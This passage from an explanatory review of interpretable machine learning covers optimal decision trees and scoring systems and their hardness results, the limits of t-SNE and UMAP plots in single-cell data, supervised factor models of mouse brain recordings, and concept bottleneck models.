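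Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that such failures are possible at any depth. For each depth limit there are data on which a greedy tree does barely better than a coin toss although a nearly perfect tree exists. Real data are usually kinder. Earlier studies that they cite found an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and as much as ten points on some datasets. A greedy algorithm gives no sign of how large the gap is, so a user can't tell a bad search from a bad type of model. (On a classic test problem called Monk 2, CART needed 16 leaves to do worse than an optimal tree with nine.)

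### What the hardness theorems cover

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of finding the best decision tree is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found one. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

Accepting a slightly larger tree does not help in the worst case. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that finding an accurate tree within any constant factor of the smallest, such as 2 or 100, is NP-hard. This holds even if the learner can get the right answer for any input, which a hospital with a fixed set of records cannot do.

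Their proof starts from the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, which is known to be hard. They turn the network into a yes-or-no function whose smallest tree grows with the size of that set. A fast method for finding nearly smallest trees would therefore solve the original problem. This step rules out only fast methods that find trees very close to the smallest. To widen the gap, they combine several copies of the function into one that is true when an odd number of the copies are true, as in the two-drug example but on a larger scale. If one copy gives a gap of 5%, fifteen copies give a factor of about two.

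*Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) showed that the problem stays hard even when the tree may be wrong on a constant fraction of inputs. Even shrinking an existing tree is NP-hard. Finding the best scoring system is also NP-hard with the logistic loss, and *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard when the aim is to balance correct alarms against false ones at chosen risk thresholds.

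These worst-case theorems make it very unlikely that anyone will find a method that is fast on every dataset, but they do not show that any particular dataset is hard. There is no reason to expect a table of hospital readmissions to encode a network puzzle. The trees in the theorem also get bigger as the number of features grows. If a user fixes the depth at three, trying every tree takes time that grows as a fixed power of the number of features, which counts as fast in theory but may not be fast enough in practice.

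Ustun and Rudin solved the scoring problem exactly on many real datasets within minutes. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) finds the smallest tree that always agrees with a given tree, and current solvers can do this when the given tree is small.

### How exact methods skip most candidates

An exact method has to prove that no better model exists, but it can do so without looking at every model. The main tool is branch and bound. Suppose a search has found a tree with a total of 0.24. For trees whose first question is about diabetes, the two branches must add at least 0.10 and 0.16 to the total, however they continue. The total is then at least 0.26, which is worse than 0.24, so the search can discard all of these trees.

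Some of these lower bounds are simple. Every branch has at least one leaf, so its penalty is at least C. If ten patients have identical records and seven of them were readmitted, any tree gets at least three of them wrong. CORELS, the rule-list algorithm behind the three-rule rearrest model, also uses the fact that a rule must apply to enough people to offset its penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, a rule that covers 0.5% of cases can't offset it, because the rule lowers the error rate by at most 0.005.

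The program also avoids a lot of work by solving each subproblem only once. Patients over 70 with high blood pressure are the same group whichever question came first, so the program can store the best subtree for them and look it up later. Five yes-or-no questions can be asked in 120 different orders that all lead to the same group. CORELS does something similar with unfinished rule lists: if two of them cover the same people, it keeps only the more accurate one.

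*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that CORELS usually found the best list within seconds on data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases. Proving that the list was the best took up to about ten minutes. If the user stops GOSDT, a tree algorithm from *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), before it finishes, it reports how far its tree could be from the optimum, which CART does not do.

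Scoring systems need one more tool. Commercial solvers are good at problems with whole numbers as long as everything else is linear, but the logistic loss is curved. RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's algorithm, replaces the curve with flat pieces called cutting planes. Since the loss l is bowl-shaped, a plane that touches it at one point λᵗ never rises above it:

$$l(\lambda) \;\ge\; l(\lambda^t) + \nabla l(\lambda^t)\cdot(\lambda - \lambda^t)$$

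The slope ∇l is easy to compute, and at any point it gives a plane that touches the loss there and never rises above it. Several of these planes together form a rough bowl with flat sides, which lies under the curved bowl of the true loss. The solver finds the best whole-number points for the rough bowl, the program adds a new plane there, and the process repeats. The best total on the rough bowl can't be higher than the true optimum, and the total for the best score found so far can't be lower, so when the two totals are equal, that score is optimal.

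This simple method can stall because each new plane makes the whole-number problem harder, and the solver has to finish solving it every round. On artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 cases, it got stuck after 86 rounds and had a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM avoids this by allowing fractions at first. If a solution has 2.4 points, the program splits the search into one part with at most 2 points and another with at least 3. It adds planes only when a solution is whole. On the same data, it reached a score within 10% of the optimum after 9 minutes, and the best score after 234 minutes and 11,665 planes.

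### The price of thresholds

Most exact tree methods accept only yes-or-no features, so someone first has to turn age into questions such as "over 50?" and "over 51?". GOSDT can place a threshold between each pair of neighboring values in the data, which guarantees that the best tree is still among the candidates. But a blood test with 5,000 different results then becomes 4,999 features.

Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, cut each continuous feature into at most 100 intervals, but this still turned the 23 columns of the FICO loan data into 758 yes-or-no features and the 10 columns of another credit dataset into 375. Babbar and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a full search to depth d with k features involves on the order of (2k)ᵈ subproblems. At depth five, this is about 200 million subproblems for 23 features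 and 8 × 10¹⁵ for 758.

Using fewer thresholds makes the search faster, but then the "optimal" tree is only the best one that uses those thresholds. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains a black box made of boosted trees, keeps the thresholds they use, and runs GOSDT on only those. On the COMPAS and FICO data, this method reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial tree optimizer, with similar results on test cases.

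### Why rounding is not enough

The obvious shortcut for building a scoring system, fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the weights, can fail. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on become 5, 6, 0, 0, 0, so only two features are left. If twenty of the lost features had weights of about 0.25, the score of a patient with all of them would be 5 points too low, as many points as the first feature is worth.

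Analysts usually keep the model short by adding a penalty on the total size of the weights (the lasso), which pushes many of them to zero. But to leave only a handful of features, the penalty must be so strong that it also shrinks and distorts the remaining weights.

More careful rounding works better. Rounding each of 20 weights up or down gives about a million combinations. Ustun and Rudin round one weight at a time, each time choosing the change that gives the best total, and then adjust weights one by one until no single change helps. Like a greedy tree, this method can miss an improvement that needs two changes at once, so RiskSLIM uses it only to find good candidates during its exact search.

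Rounded scores can still be useful. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) start from a fitted equation for credit or fraud risk, which in one case used 42 features. They drop the weakest features, give the strongest remaining one 5 points, and scale the others in proportion, rounding to whole points with a minimum of 1 so that none disappears. Strengths of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 become 5, 3 and 1. On four financial datasets, dropping weak features barely reduced predictive performance. Some of the simplified rules still predicted well even though they ranked people differently from the original equation. But these results don't show how much better the best possible scorecard would be.

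### From thousands of cases to hundreds of thousands

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues reported that optimal trees could be computed in about ten minutes for datasets with up to thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features. Optimal scoring systems took up to an hour for datasets of similar size.

The SPLIT algorithm of Babbar and colleagues gains speed by accepting a weaker guarantee of optimality. They noticed that in nearly optimal trees, the questions near the leaves are mostly the ones a greedy algorithm would choose. So SPLIT tries every combination of questions only near the top of the tree and completes each candidate greedily. After finding the best top, it replaces the greedy parts below with optimal ones. In the two-drug example, searching just the first level is enough. When SPLIT tries drug a, the greedy step then picks drug b, and the resulting tree makes no errors. If there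 were three drugs and patients recovered only after taking an odd number of them, the search would have to cover two levels.

On bicycle rental data, with trees up to five levels deep, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT took about 10, with similar results on test cases. A faster variant that searches one level at a time usually took about a second. The same idea speeds up the search for the whole Rashomon set, which matters if experts are to choose among many good models. Finding ten such sets for the bicycle data took almost four hours with the exact method and just over three minutes with the new one. On four of the six datasets tested, more than 90% of the trees the new method returned belonged to the set. On the other two, between 50% and 60% did, and nearly all the rest were close to qualifying.

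Tu and Fan tested each method for ten minutes on a desktop computer, using five datasets of 10,459 to 786,363 cases and 230 to 758 yes-or-no features. Their method, Adaptive STreeD, builds on STreeD, an exact algorithm that stores and reuses solutions to subproblems. Adaptive STreeD picks 20 promising features with a random forest and finds the best tree that uses only those. It then keeps the features in that tree, replaces the others with new candidates, and searches again. Many cases are identical on those 20 features, so the program can merge each identical group into one weighted row.

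| Maximum depth | STreeD with all features, median seconds | Adaptive STreeD, median seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 98 | 13 |
| 4 | 607 (at the limit) | 18 |
| 5 | no tree | 42 |
| 6 | no tree | 95 |
| 7 | no tree | 224 |

Adaptive STreeD isn't guaranteed to find the best tree overall, because the features that tree needs may never all be among its 20 at the same time. In 60 of the 75 comparisons where both methods finished with a tree, its training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of full STreeD's.

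The exact method's failure beyond depth four may not matter much on these data. Test accuracy peaked at depth three for two datasets, at four for two others and at five for the FICO data, and deeper trees mostly overfitted. A tree with seven levels can also have 128 leaves, which is too many to fit on an index card.

Exact scoring systems seem to have advanced less. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) extends RiskSLIM with a limit on the number of questions, but it still trains on a small sample of the cases to save time. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, give up exactness and build scores by boosting. On classification tasks, their scores were about as accurate as those of AutoScore and needed 60% fewer rules on average. AutoScore is a common tool that ranks features, cuts them into ranges and assigns points.

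### Language models that propose the rules

All of these methods choose among columns that someone has prepared. A doctor might prefer a rule based on the ratio of two blood tests, or on a fall in lung function over five years, but adding a column for every possible ratio and change would make the search infeasible. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues use language models to suggest the few ratios and changes that make medical sense.

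The AgentScore system has a language model write candidate rules in a fixed format. The model is given only summary statistics, not patient records. An ordinary program then tests each rule on the data and rejects it if it predicts too poorly or overlaps too much with rules already kept. A second language-model agent removes rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles a short checklist, which it revises based on how well each version predicts. The ordinary program sets how many points count as high risk.

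They tested it on eight tasks from intensive-care and hospital records, such as predicting deaths and long stays. These are the average AUCs:

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk (approximate scoring system) | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists (exact, one point per item) | 0.62 |
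| Language model alone, without the tests | 0.59 |

The tests on real data clearly matter, since the language model does worst of all without them. AgentScore's lead over the other score builders is less clear than the averages suggest. It beat FasterRisk, RiskSLIM and Optimal Checklists on only three of the eight tasks. Its average is higher because each of the others did badly on several tasks. It also had richer rules to choose from than RiskSLIM, so its advantage may not come from a better search.

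AgentScore's checklists did better than established clinical scores on patients from other institutions. One of these tests used Canadian cystic fibrosis patients after training on British patients. Eighteen clinicians compared four of the checklists with FasterRisk scores and preferred to deploy AgentScore's in 81% of judgments. They were told to assume that both predicted equally well, so their preferences measure only how usable the checklists looked.

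In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the language model write the whole set of rules as a short program, then make small edits based on which patients the program gets wrong. They report accuracy comparable to the best standard methods, with the clearest advantages on small datasets and rare outcomes, where medical knowledge can presumably make up for the lack of data. Neither system can prove that its rules are close to optimal, and the language model may never propose a useful pattern that no doctor has written about.

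### When the domain adds its own rules

Some requirements make the search easier. A limit of five items removes nearly all the candidates, and RiskSLIM can use it to tighten its bounds. Ustun and Rudin list other requirements that users can add directly, such as including male or female but not both, using at most three age thresholds, or including high blood pressure whenever the score includes sex. Rounding can't reliably satisfy such requirements, and greedy tree methods have trouble with any rule about the tree as a whole.

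Some constraints make the optimization harder, even though they leave fewer models to consider. In a falling rule list, each rule must predict a lower risk than the one before, so that staff can identify the most urgent patients with the fewest questions. Rudin and colleagues note that this makes the list more useful but harder to optimize. One likely reason is that the program can't reuse solutions to subproblems as easily. Normally, the best rules for the remaining patients do not depend on the earlier rules, so the program can store them and use them again. In a falling list, they also depend on the risk predicted by the previous rule. For example, a rule predicting 45% is allowed after one predicting 60%, but not after one predicting 40%. The program therefore has to solve the problem for the same group of patients again for each different ceiling.

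Each requirement that users think of only after seeing a model, such as the limit on false alarms in the seizure score, also means another run. If each run takes an hour, five such requirements take most of a working day.

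## What is lost when data are reduced to a few dimensions?

Describing each case by two or three numbers instead of thousands makes a dataset easy to look at, but usually loses some of the relationships between cases. Popular plotting methods keep groups together fairly well but distort distances badly. The few numbers that describe the data best are often poor inputs for a model that has to predict something.

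Scoring systems and trees start from columns that are already meaningful. A biologist who measures the activity of 2,000 genes in each of 10,000 cells also has a table, but no five of its columns are enough to describe a cell. A low-dimensional representation replaces the columns with a few new numbers, each computed from many of the original ones. If there are two numbers per cell, each cell can be plotted as a point.

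People looking at a plot take nearby dots to be similar and separate clumps to be different groups, without being taught to. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated." They found clusters of retracted papers by plotting a collection of abstracts, and such plots also expose duplicated samples and wrong labels. But they admit that people find it hard to stop believing a misleading plot.

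### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP choose what to keep

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps variance. It finds the direction along which the cases differ most, then the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first new number is a weighted sum of the old columns:

$$z_1 = w_1 \cdot x, \quad \text{where } w_1 \text{ has length 1 and makes the variance of } z_1 \text{ as large as possible}$$

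Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces a dataset's columns to a few weighted sums, chosen so that the original columns can be rebuilt with the least squared error possible for that number of sums. The earliest PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find, from 1960, shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

The dimensions with the most variance are not necessarily the most important. Suppose two blood measurements rise and fall together, so that their sum accounts for 99% of the variance and their difference for 1%. If a disease depends only on the difference, reducing the data to the first principal component discards all the information about the disease, even though it keeps 99% of the variance.

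t-SNE keeps near neighbors instead. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, set out how it works. The program first gives every pair of cases a similarity p, using a bell curve around each case, so that near neighbors get high values and everyone else gets almost zero. The curve is narrower where cases are crowded. A setting called perplexity controls, roughly, how many neighbors count. The program then gives every pair of dots in the plot a similarity q and moves the dots to make the two sets of values match:

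$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+|y_i-y_j|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1+|y_k-y_l|^2)^{-1}}, \qquad \text{minimize} \;\; \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Here yᵢ is the position of dot i. Two dots move closer together if their p is larger than their q, and apart if it is smaller.

The sum penalizes the two kinds of mistake very differently. A pair of neighbors drawn too far apart, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, adds 0.01 × log 10, or about 0.023. A pair of strangers drawn too close, with the values swapped, adds about −0.002. Drawing strangers too close is penalized only because all the q values must add up to 1, which leaves less for the true neighbors. So t-SNE favors keeping neighbors together over getting large distances right.

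Reducing data to a few dimensions can also cut continuous data into pieces. Calder and colleagues studied what happens as the number of points grows without limit. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional data and a one-dimensional plot, they prove that there is a single smooth best arrangement, but also infinitely many broken ones that are just as good by a slightly relaxed standard. The data do not determine where the breaks in those arrangements should fall.

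UMAP follows the same plan with a different loss, which also directly penalizes drawing strangers close together.

### Data that no plot can show correctly

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that two dimensions are too few for most possible patterns of neighbors, even if a plot has to preserve only which points are near each other.

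They represent a dataset as a graph, in which a link joins each pair of neighbors. A plot preserves the graph at level α if there is a distance r such that

$$\text{neighbors are less than } r \text{ apart, and all other pairs are at least } \alpha r \text{ apart}$$

At α = 1, a circle of radius r around any dot contains its neighbors and no other dots. A higher α requires a gap in distance between neighbors and non-neighbors, and a lower α allows some overlap.

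A star graph shows why this can be difficult. Its middle point is a neighbor of every outer point, but no two outer points are neighbors. At α = 1, the outer points must all lie within r of the middle but at least r from each other. In two dimensions, this works for at most five outer points, because any two must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the middle.

Snoeck and colleagues extend the argument beyond flat pages by using a space's doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that any ball can be covered by 2ᵈ balls of half its radius. In the star, the outer points lie in a ball of radius r. Two outer points in the same half-size ball would be less than r apart and would count as neighbors, which they are not, so each half-size ball can hold only one. Therefore 2ᵈ must be at least the number of outer points, and a star with 1,000 of them needs a doubling dimension of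 at least ten.

Most graphs are like the star in the two ways that matter. A short chain of links connects any two points, so the whole graph has to fit in a small ball. But it also takes many groups of mutual neighbors to account for all the points, so covering the graph takes many small balls. For graphs with n points, where n is more than 82, Snoeck and colleagues prove that all but a tiny fraction (at most 2 to the power −n/5) need

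$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2 n - 2}{2\log_2(8/\alpha)}, \qquad \text{which at } \alpha = 1 \text{ is} \quad \frac{\log_2 n - 2}{6}$$

This limit rules out a flat plot only for datasets of more than about a million points. The doubling dimension of the plane is 3, because eight half-size discs are enough to cover a full disc and four are not. Four have the same total area as the full disc, so they could cover it only without overlapping, which is impossible for discs. The formula exceeds 3 only when log₂ n exceeds 20. For 10,000 cells it gives less than 2, so it does not rule out a flat plot.

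The theorem's limit is so weak because it covers any space with a consistent notion of distance, including spaces that nobody could draw. Snoeck and colleagues prove much stronger limits for normed spaces, where points can be added and scaled. In Euclidean space at α = 1, nearly all graphs need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions. That is more than 660 dimensions for 10,000 points, and the limit already rules out a plane for 49 points. In any normed space, the limit is n/15 if non-neighbors must be at least 1.5r apart.

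A rough count shows why the number of dimensions has to grow so fast. There are about 2 to the power n²/2 possible graphs on n points, and each needs a different layout. A layout in d dimensions has only n × d coordinates, so d has to grow roughly in proportion to n for there to be enough different layouts.

But "nearly all graphs" is a poor description of real data because it gives every pattern of neighbors equal weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each pair were neighbors. Among 10,000 cells, each would have about 5,000 neighbors, and two cells that share a neighbor would be no more likely than any other pair to be neighbors themselves. Biologists usually count a few dozen neighbors per cell at most, and these tend to be close to one another.

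Snoeck and colleagues therefore also consider graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbors. The steep limit for Euclidean space then disappears. The general limit remains, but when each point has 30 neighbors, it exceeds 3 only at around ten million points. Even these graphs link points at random, so they lack the local order of real data.

Clusters help less than one might expect. Suppose all members of a cluster are neighbors and the links between clusters are random. At α = 1, the general limit depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. But when the required gap is α = 1.5, the limit becomes (log₂ n)/4, which rules out the plane for more than 4,096 points.

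In all these results, a plot fails if it misplaces a single pair of points. They don't show whether a biologist's actual plot gets 1% or 90% of the neighbors wrong, so that has to be measured.

### The dispute over plots of single cells

Biologists who study single cells usually compress each cell's gene activity to a few dozen numbers with PCA and then to two with t-SNE or UMAP. They use the resulting plots to identify cell types, check whether cells from two experiments match, and trace how cells develop. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested what this compression preserves and concluded that the plots do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

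They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors before and after the reduction. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells on either list that are not on both. It averaged more than 0.7 in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, so a cell kept at most about 14 of its 30 neighbors on average. PCA with 50 dimensions also lost many neighbors, so the final step to two dimensions did not cause all of the loss.

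Reducing the data also distorted the relationships between cell types. Chari and Pachter ranked the types by their distance from each other in the reduced data and compared the rankings with those in the full data. The correlations were 0.4 or lower, and some rankings were reversed.

In data on mouse embryos, Chari and Pachter also found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were equally far from one another. Some groups were tight and others very spread out, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way. At most three points can be equally far apart in two dimensions, so any flat plot must distort the larger groups. They add that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells correct to within 20% would take 1,842 dimensions. However, that figure comes from a lemma that gives a number of dimensions sufficient for any dataset, and a particular dataset may need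 far fewer.

These errors can lead to a wrong decision. Chari and Pachter used two competing programs, MNN and Scanorama, to merge two sets of pancreas cells. In the full data, both programs mixed the cells about equally well. In the UMAP plots, only MNN seemed to have mixed them, so a biologist who relied on the plots would have rejected Scanorama without good reason.

Picasso is a neural network that arranges cells in any outline the user chooses. In their best-known argument, its developers had it draw an elephant and compared the result with plots made by t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. They scored each plot on how well it kept the distances between the centers of cell types and the spread within each type. On three datasets, the elephant did as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP, and PCA did best.

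Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but rejected the conclusion. Both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. In the plots, t-SNE and UMAP visibly separate the cell types while the elephant mixes them, but neither score measures this.

They added scores for how well a plot keeps similar cells together. One is neighbor accuracy, the share of a cell's ten nearest dots that belong to its own type. It was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on every dataset, and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. Another is neighbor recall, the share of a cell's ten nearest neighbors in the full data that are still among its ten nearest in the plot. It was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for PCA and the elephant, but no method reached 40%.

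A plot can have high accuracy and low recall. For example, a plot of 20 cell types with 500 cells each could give each type its own cluster but scatter the cells at random within it. Nearly all of a cell's nearest dots would then be of the right type, but only about 2% of its original neighbors would still be among the nearest ten. The real plots have recall above 15%, so they also keep some order within the clusters, though not much.

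The original studies had identified the cell types by clustering the same gene data, so using those types to judge the embeddings risks circularity. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while PCA and the elephant-shaped embedding did not.

It is unresolved whether a cell's neighbors predict its type less well in two dimensions than in more. Chari and Pachter found that they do, but Lause and colleagues found that neighbors predict type at least as well in two-dimensional plots as in the full data. The teams used different datasets and different numbers of neighbors (50 and 10), and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

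The elephant argument fails, but the other findings stand. Lause and colleagues agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. They still recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, provided that someone then checks each hypothesis in the full data.

This matters for any model that uses such a plot to justify a decision. If a patient's dot lies in a large clump of high-risk patients, that is a reasonable hint. But the three nearest dots may well not be the three most similar patients. (Image models that judge similarity in a network's latent space need a separate check.)

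### Marking where a plot is distorted

Some distortion is inevitable, so several groups have built tools that show where it occurs. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) describes a program that gives each cell a reliability score. For each cell, the program lists the half of all cells that are nearest to it in the data before the final reduction, and the half that are nearest to it in the plot. It then checks whether distances in the plot increase in a similar way along both lists. It repeats the calculation after shuffling each gene's values among the cells, to find the scores that chance would produce. The program calls a cell dubious if its score falls within the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it reaches the top 5%.

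The method flagged about 4.8% of the cells as dubious in a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. Many of the dubious cells were in small clusters. One type of neuron appeared as two separate clusters, although the gene activity in the two was nearly identical. Raising t-SNE's perplexity setting from 40 to 230 reduced the dubious share to 0.5% and joined the two clusters.

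The test is lenient because it compares each cell with random placement and uses half of the dataset at once, so a cell can pass even if it has lost most of its nearest neighbors. It classified 93% of the cells in the original plot as trustworthy.

*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) replaces each cell's dot with a small ellipse. Mapmakers use ellipses in the same way to show how a flat map stretches the globe. A large ellipse means the plot inflates distances around that cell, and an elongated one means it stretches them mostly in one direction.

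One simulation drew 500 points from each of two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other. UMAP plotted the clusters at about the same size, but the ellipses were clearly smaller in the wide cluster, where the plot had squeezed the points together. In a plot of 2,683 blood cells, the ellipses suggested that UMAP had merged two groups of monocytes, a kind of white blood cell. When the user moves the cursor over a region, the program redraws it with distances closer to the original ones. It can do this for only one region at a time because no flat picture would be accurate everywhere.

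The ellipses are estimates that depend on settings such as the number of neighbors. Because they describe smooth stretching, they don't work well where the plot has separated points that were neighbors in the original data, so the program flags those places separately.

### Factors that also have to predict

Researchers in medicine and neuroscience often want a few numbers that show the data, as a plot does, but also predict an outcome and make sense to an expert. Work on brain recordings shows that these aims conflict.

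Some mice develop depression-like behavior after severe social stress, and others do not. *Is depression a disorder of electrical brain networks?* (Grossman and Dzirasa, 2019) reports that activity in emotion-related brain regions was more synchronized in the vulnerable mice. If researchers could find the network responsible, they might be able to treat the condition by stimulating the right place in the brain. Experts can't name this network in advance, as they would name the concepts in a concept layer, because nobody knows yet what it is.

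In *Cross-Spectral Factor Analysis* (2017), Gallagher, Ulrich and colleagues developed a method for finding such networks. They recorded voltages from 11 brain regions in 26 mice, 12 of which carried a mutation used to model bipolar disorder. Each mouse spent five minutes in its home cage, five in an open field and ten hanging by its tail, which is very stressful. The method describes each short stretch of recording as a mixture of a few networks, or factors. Each factor specifies which regions are active, at which frequencies, and how closely they are synchronized, so a neuroscientist can interpret it. The factors predicted which situation a mouse was in and whether it had the mutation about as well as common methods that are harder to interpret.

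Talbot, Dunson and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Autoencoders Learn Robust Joint Factor Models of Neural Activity*, used the same recordings to show how description and prediction conflict. For each second of recording, they measured the strength of 56 frequencies in each of the 11 regions and the synchrony at those frequencies for each of the 55 pairs of regions. They then reduced these 3,696 numbers to five factors.

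Factors chosen only to rebuild the recordings predicted whether a mouse was under stress with an AUC of 0.77. Choosing the factors to predict stress as well raised the AUC to 0.93, but it also raised the error in rebuilding the recordings by a third, from 0.21 to 0.28. For the mutation, the AUC rose only from 0.57 to 0.66. The strongest patterns in a brain recording tend to come from movement or even blinking. With only five factors available, those patterns take up the factors needed to capture a weaker pattern related to stress.

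The objective makes the trade-off explicit. In the version of Talbot, Dunson and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating a brain network predictive of stress and genotype with supervised autoencoders*, it is, apart from some penalties,

$$\text{minimize} \;\; \sum_{i} \;\mu \cdot \text{loss}(x_i, \hat{x}_i) + \text{loss}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here xᵢ is one second of recording, yᵢ is the outcome, hats mark values the model computes from the factors, and μ sets the weight given to the description. An encoder, which can be a neural network, computes the factors from the recording alone.

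Older methods also used the outcome to estimate the factors during training, but had to estimate them without it for new animals. In a simulation with ten true networks, five factors and an outcome that depended on the weakest network, such a method had an AUC of 0.50 on new cases, no better than guessing. The encoder reached 0.71, the same as logistic regression on all the original data, and its factor closely matched the true network.

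A factor must also be usable. Adding more factors would improve prediction, but it would spread the relevant pattern across several of them, and a neuroscientist would no longer know where to stimulate. Talbot and colleagues therefore let a single factor make the prediction. But training can shrink that factor's pattern of brain activity to almost nothing while the factor still predicts the outcome, which would make it accurate but meaningless. They prevent this by requiring every factor's pattern to have the same overall size. The resulting stress network identified a stimulation target that earlier experiments had used to change the behavior of mice, which is good evidence that the network reflects something real.

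Even so, the factors a scientist looks at may not be the ones the prediction depends on. Tu, Talbot and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a closely related kind of model in *Supervising the Decoder of Variational Autoencoders to Improve Scientific Utility*. Scientists interpret the decoder, which rebuilds the data from the factors. But the prediction depends on the encoder, which computes the factors from the data. When the encoder is trained to predict, the factors can come to hold information that the decoder does not express.

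In their test, they kept the decoder and classifier fixed and retrained the encoder only to match the decoder. On the MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 16.0%, where guessing would get about 10%. With a simpler, human-readable decoder that just adds up patterns, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 65.7%. The decoder therefore did not faithfully explain the prediction. Rudin raises the same objection to post hoc explanations, although here the explanation is part of the model.

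Tu and colleagues' remedy is to make the decoder learn from the outcome and require the encoder to match the decoder throughout. Accuracy on the digits was 93.1% with the flexible decoder but 65.2% with the readable one, barely better than the 63.5% from factors that ignored the outcome. On recordings of human brain waves, the readable version scored 37.1%, compared with 60.2% when the encoder was free to deviate.

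They also offer a compromise with two encoders. One matches the decoder, and the other makes the predictions but is penalized for differing from the first. With the readable decoder, this restored accuracy to 97.8% on the digits and 60.0% on the brain waves. The factors behind the prediction again differ from those shown, but the model now measures the difference.

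## Can a model be made to decide through concepts that experts have named?

Researchers can make a neural network score a list of concepts that experts have named and then decide from those scores alone. Networks built this way are often nearly as accurate as black boxes. But a concept score can carry information beyond the named concept, and preventing this usually lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete.

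The factors in the brain recordings got their meaning only when scientists looked at them afterwards. A concept bottleneck model needs the names first. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present form and tested it on knee X-rays. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed space in the joint. The dataset had 36,369 X-rays, with radiologists' scores for ten such signs and an overall grade from 0 to 3. The model has two stages:

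$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here x is the X-ray, ĉ is the list of ten concept scores and ŷ is the predicted grade. The first stage, g, is a deep network whose workings nobody can follow, so a reader can trace the decision back to the scores but not to the pixels. The second stage, f, can be a simple weighted sum, although Koh and colleagues used a small neural network to grade the knees.

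Suppose the second stage computes the grade as 0.6 times the score for spurs plus 0.4 times the score for narrowing (invented weights). The first stage gives a patient 3 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, so the grade is 2.2. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0. This corrects the grade to 0.4, and the radiologist didn't have to know how the network works internally.

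### Three ways to train the two stages

Each stage has its own loss:

$$\text{concept loss} = \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big), \qquad \text{label loss} = \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\text{concepts}_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The radiologists' score for concept j on X-ray i is cᵢⱼ, and yᵢ is the true grade. Independent training fits g to minimize the concept loss and f to minimize the label loss, with the radiologists' own scores as f's input. Sequential training produces the same g but trains f on g's predicted scores, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits g and f together to minimize the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. When λ is small, the network can depart from the radiologists' scores to make better decisions.

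Koh and colleagues also tested the design on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color:

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concepts cost nothing on the knees and between 2 and 7 percentage points on the birds.

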